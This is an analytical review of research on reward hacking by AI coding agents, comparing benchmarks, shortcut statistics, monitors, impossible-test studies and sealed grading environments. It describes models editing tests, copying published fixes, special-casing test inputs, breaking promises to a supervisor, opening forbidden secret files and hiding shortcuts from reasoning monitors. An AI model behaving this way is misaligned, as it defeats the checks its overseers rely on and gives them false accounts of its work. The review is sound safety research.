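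Vague requests are harder to grade because there may be several reasonable responses, and the tests have to accept them all. Keeping a benchmark private also helps keep its answers out of future models' training data, but it prevents outsiders from checking the benchmark. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because anyone can read their tasks and tests, but nobody outside Cursor can do the same for CursorBench. Datacurve published DeepSWE in full, including the agents' attempts, so outsiders can check its low error rates, but the solutions may now be in the training data of models trained after May 2026.

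## 2025 and 2026: policies that pass the tests without doing the task

A wrong program can pass its tests because the model made a mistake that the tests miss, or because it wrote code to satisfy the tests instead of doing the task. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from DeepSWE. In the first, an agent had to add support for assigning new values to array elements at regular steps, such as every second element. Its code went wrong when the new values came from the same array, a case the tests didn't cover. In the second, a test checked only that one piece of compressed data was smaller than another. The agent passed it by cutting the end off valid compressed data, which made the data unreadable.

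Both programs are false positives, but only the second is reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team's paper, treats all reward hacking as a special case of false positives. That doesn't quite fit an agent that copies the developers' published fix, because the code it submits may be correct. The reward is still misleading, because the model found the fix instead of working it out. Training on that reward teaches the model to search for fixes, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Additional tests of the code could not reveal that the fix was copied.

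### Which shortcuts go with success

The Qwen team first tried to close off the known shortcuts. It removed later changes from each project's version history, since these could contain the fix, and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then searched the records of a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts for suspicious behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
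|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the fix to the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up fixes elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts with the first five behaviours succeeded less often than average, and the team takes this as a sign that hardening the environment had made those behaviours less rewarding. But a model may tamper with tests mainly when it is stuck, so these attempts could have a low pass rate even if tampering helps. Similarly, solutions may be easiest to find for well-known projects whose bugs the model could have fixed without them. A fair comparison would need attempts at the same tasks with and without each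 shortcut.

Attempts that retrieved the solution were rare and accounted for only about one in twenty passes. But a policy gradient reinforces behavior that earns above-average reward, so even a rare one with a 72% success rate can become more common during training.

### A monitor that penalises shortcuts

The team responded with a monitor that checks the whole record of an attempt, including commands, network requests and edited files, for suspicious patterns on a list, such as searching for the original pull request. A match reduces the reward. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer reads some recent attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any new shortcuts to the list.

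The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without the monitor and tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro. These are the averages, with the last two rows calculated from the others:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a flagged shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passes with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passes without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
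| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Pass rate among unflagged attempts | 64.6% | 61.3% |

With the monitor, the overall pass rate fell by almost eight points, so the model would have appeared worse to anyone looking only at test results. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while passes without a flagged shortcut dropped sharply.

Unflagged passes rose by 20 points because the monitored version made many more attempts without a flagged shortcut. Such attempts succeeded about as often in both versions, so the rise is not evidence of better programming skill. The comparison is rough, because the unmonitored model may have taken shortcuts on tasks that were easier or harder than average, but it suggests that this model was looking up answers to many problems it could have solved itself.

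The number of genuine passes among the 60.5% is also uncertain, because the same monitor supplied the penalty in training and classified passes as clean. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't detect, the penalty would not have discouraged it, and the table would count the resulting passes as clean. Updating the list of patterns reduces this risk, but the reviewer that updates it may also miss some shortcuts.

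To check this independently, someone would run both versions on tasks whose solutions have never been public, with the web blocked and the version history removed. People who had no part in building the monitor would then read a random sample of the unflagged passes from each version, without knowing which version produced them. If the monitored model's score stayed about the same and the readers found few shortcuts, the 60.5% would be credible. The same check would show how well the unmonitored model does when it can't look anything up.

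### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task description, and tells the model to follow the description. Any pass then counts as cheating, without anyone having to recognise the shortcut. In the median task, a *one-off* change would replace the expected output of 2 for [3, 1, 2] with 3. A *conflicting* change would keep the original test and add a second one that expects 3 for the same list, so no ordinary function could pass both.

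In the main experiments, the model could read and edit the tests, though its instructions forbade changing them. It could submit up to ten times. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, whose programs fit in a single file, it passed only 2.9%.

The 54% is the more convincing of the two SWE-bench figures because a model can't take two contradictory tests as information about what the developers want. It might take a single altered test that way, since SWE-bench issue descriptions often leave out details that the tests check, as the audits found.

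Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases for the tested inputs or interfered with how the tests compared results.

Small changes to the instructions greatly changed how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests conflicted with their descriptions, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions, which told it to follow the description and pass all the tests. It cheated 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. No solution can fully satisfy the loosest instructions, so some of what was counted as cheating may have been an attempt to do what the prompt asked.

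On the SWE-bench version, where the instructions were already strict, the researchers let the models flag a task for a human and stop. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option is easy to add, and the models' scores on the original tasks fell only slightly.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 attempts at ImpossibleBench tasks by the newer Qwen3.5-27B, and 42 of them ended in a successful hack. The attempts came from an existing collection of records, so 42 in 103 isn't an estimate of how often the model cheats. The hacks do show that a 2026 model still cheats, sometimes after more than a hundred steps.

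Models cheated less often on Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* than on ImpossibleBench. Its tasks include shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, and thirteen models took them at rates from 0% to 13.9% (cited in Ghosh 2026, *Signed RL Environments*). The lower rates don't show that models have improved, because these tasks can be done honestly, whereas a model given an ImpossibleBench task can only cheat or fail.

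### Learning to please the grader

Impossible tests measure what a model does under pressure, but not whether it cares about the grader or is only trying hard to finish. A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do the task behave the same when the grader rewards doing the task correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these motives by changing what a model believes about its grader.

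They make two copies of a model and train each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy reads that the grader prefers one coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy reads the reverse. If the two copies then write code differently, their beliefs about who wants what must have made the difference. With R₁ as the share of programs in which the first copy uses a given style, and R₂ as the share for the second copy, the measure is

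$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Suppose the first copy's grader favors the style, and 80% of that copy's programs use it, compared with 30% of the second copy's. Then Δ is about 2.2, and the positive sign means that the model's programs follow the grader's preference.

The documents have to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things, because in early trials, documents that described only one party's preference led models to assume that everyone shared it. To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

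They then applied it to copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later copies sided more with the grader against users or developers. The gap changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the later copies had not simply become more responsive to any invented document.

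A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had promised its supervisor not to do something, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents set honesty against finishing the task:

| Share of promises broken | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

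The late model broke its promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that they taught it to lie. The 9% is more revealing, because the late model became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task.

This is good evidence that grader-pleasing grew during this run, but the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the released o3 also had safety training. The experiment doesn't show that faulty tests caused the growth. Reinforcement learning could produce the same habit with perfect tests, since pleasing a perfect grader also earns full reward. Training a model to cheat on tests does seem to strengthen the habit. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained this way shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with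 33 for the original.

### Why penalising written reasoning can backfire

Reasoning models often write down that they are about to take a shortcut, so their reasoning is an obvious place to look for one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that only read the reasoning would have made the penalty look far more successful than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

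Qwen's monitor checks actions for evidence, so it avoids the most direct form of this problem. But any penalty that depends on detection rewards a policy for escaping detection, and a model can do that by changing its actions as well as what it writes.

A model's reasoning can also omit a shortcut even without a penalty. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

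Meek and colleagues intervene in this internal activity while the model runs, without further training. They look for a direction in the model's hidden states that separates sentences in which it cheats from those in which it declines to. If the state moves too far in the cheating direction, they push it back to a set limit. They change nothing below that limit, which helps preserve the model's other abilities. The method significantly reduced cheating, but so did listing principles against cheating in the prompt. Meek and colleagues expect the list to become less effective during long tasks. Both remedies are applied after the model has learned to cheat, so they don't fix the reward that led it to do so.

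### Hiding the tests and sealing the environment

A model can't edit or copy tests that it never sees. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored those scores. Read-only access reduced cheating most in models that usually edited the tests, but it did not stop models from writing special cases for the test inputs.

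Models can learn well without seeing the tests. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter agent on machine-written tasks while hiding both the grading tests and the reference fix. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 37.2% to 61.5%. But across the five batches of training tasks, only 28% to 38% of the requirements in the descriptions matched at least one grading test, so an agent could ignore many requirements and still earn the reward.

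A model can also learn about hidden tests if the grader returns detailed results to it. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions on one task to extract information about the hidden tests.

Cursor's experiment with SWE-Bench Pro showed that blocking the web and removing future changes from the version history deal with copied fixes more directly than a penalty does. Blocking the web is harder when a task needs outside services. Ghosh's environments imitate those services inside a sealed system, so the agent can, for example, send a message to a chat service and get a normal reply without anything leaving the system. A separate process that the agent can't reach records every command and network request, and signs the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The reward depends only on this record and the final state of the work,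 not on the agent's own report.

The record of an agent's actions can show violations that leave no trace in the finished work. In one task, an agent had to replace a leaked credential without opening files that held other services' secrets. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 opened such a file in 11 of 24 attempts, each time by searching the whole project for the leaked credential. These attempts would have passed a test of the final state. When the instructions restated the rule at that step and explained that it applied to searches, the count fell to 0 of 24. Many of the violations may thus have been careless rather than deliberate, but a reward that didn't penalize them would still have reinforced them.

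Reading the record is useful only if the reader can recognise a shortcut. The language-model monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. At the lower rates, a training penalty would miss much of the cheating, and the model would still be rewarded for methods the monitor did not detect.

### Testing the graders

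Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs its grader on honest solutions, which must score 1, and on scripted cheats, which must score 0. The three released tasks come with 40 different cheats, including faked test runs. In 127 attempts at eight hardened tasks, Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that a grader rewarded. This is encouraging, but a true rate of about 2% could still produce none in that many attempts. The attempts also came from a finished model, whereas a policy in training would have many more chances to find a gap in the grader and would be rewarded for using it. Ghosh's company licenses more tasks of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

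Yao and colleagues audit the tests after a model has passed them. For each passing attempt, an AI agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes new tests for any that the attempt seems to violate. A new test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second agent then discards tests for requirements that aren't in the description.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Rejected by the audit |
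|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| Total | 4,487 | 34.4% |

The DeepSWE figure is surprisingly high, given that Datacurve's own audit found that its tests wrongly accepted only 0.3%. The two audits used different standards: Datacurve had a language model judge whether each attempt solved the problem, while Yao and colleagues searched for any violated requirement, including unstated ones that follow from the project's documentation. DeepSWE's tasks are large and their descriptions short, so such a search can find many violations, many of them open to interpretation. The 34.4% includes honest oversights as well as reward hacking, so it isn't a rate of cheating. AI agents made all the judgements, and a human review of a random sample would make the total easier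 to trust.

A reduced version of the audit is too unreliable to supply a training reward without further checks. It examines only a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. Yao and colleagues report that, on three of the benchmarks, it caught 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit rejected, at about 15% of the cost. But it rejected 63.6% of all passing attempts, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 64%. The full audit confirmed 49% of the reduced version's rejections and also rejected 33% of the attempts that the reduced version had accepted. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague task descriptions for the disagreement.

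### Does the reward have to keep changing?

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that graders must develop along with the models they grade. It supports this partly with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. But the theorem applied equally to the weak models of 2021, so it can't explain why a particular grader would become less effective over time.

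The better argument is that training changes which errors matter, as it did in the median example, where the policy stopped writing the wrong programs that the tests could catch. Similarly, when the team used a language model to judge web pages from their code and screenshots, the policy learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. A judge that operated the pages in a browser avoided this problem and led to better results.

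The opposing view is that most of these failures come from poorly built environments. Agents copied fixes because they could reach them, and edited tests because they had permission to change the files. Developers can fix these problems once, without designing a new reward for each generation of models. The Qwen team's results partly support this view, since the shortcut most clearly associated with success was retrieving a solution, which a fully sealed environment would prevent.

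Sealing the environment doesn't help when the tests leave out requirements. Yao and colleagues found that tests written before anyone had seen an attempt at the task caught only 13.4% of the passes that the full audit rejected. This figure depends on the full audit being correct, but it fits EvalPlus's 2023 finding that the most useful tests were those that had caught other models' mistakes. Test-writers need to see what current models get wrong, and this changes as the models change. Ghosh's method allows for these changes because each newly discovered cheat becomes part of the next version of the task.

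No one yet knows how often a well-built grader needs such revision. Researchers could find out by doing a long training run in a sealed environment with fixed tests and having outside reviewers regularly examine a random sample of the passing attempts. If the share of bad passes stayed low as the policy improved, a fixed reward would have been good enough for that run. We can't tell from the Qwen team's unmonitored run, because its agents could still find published solutions.
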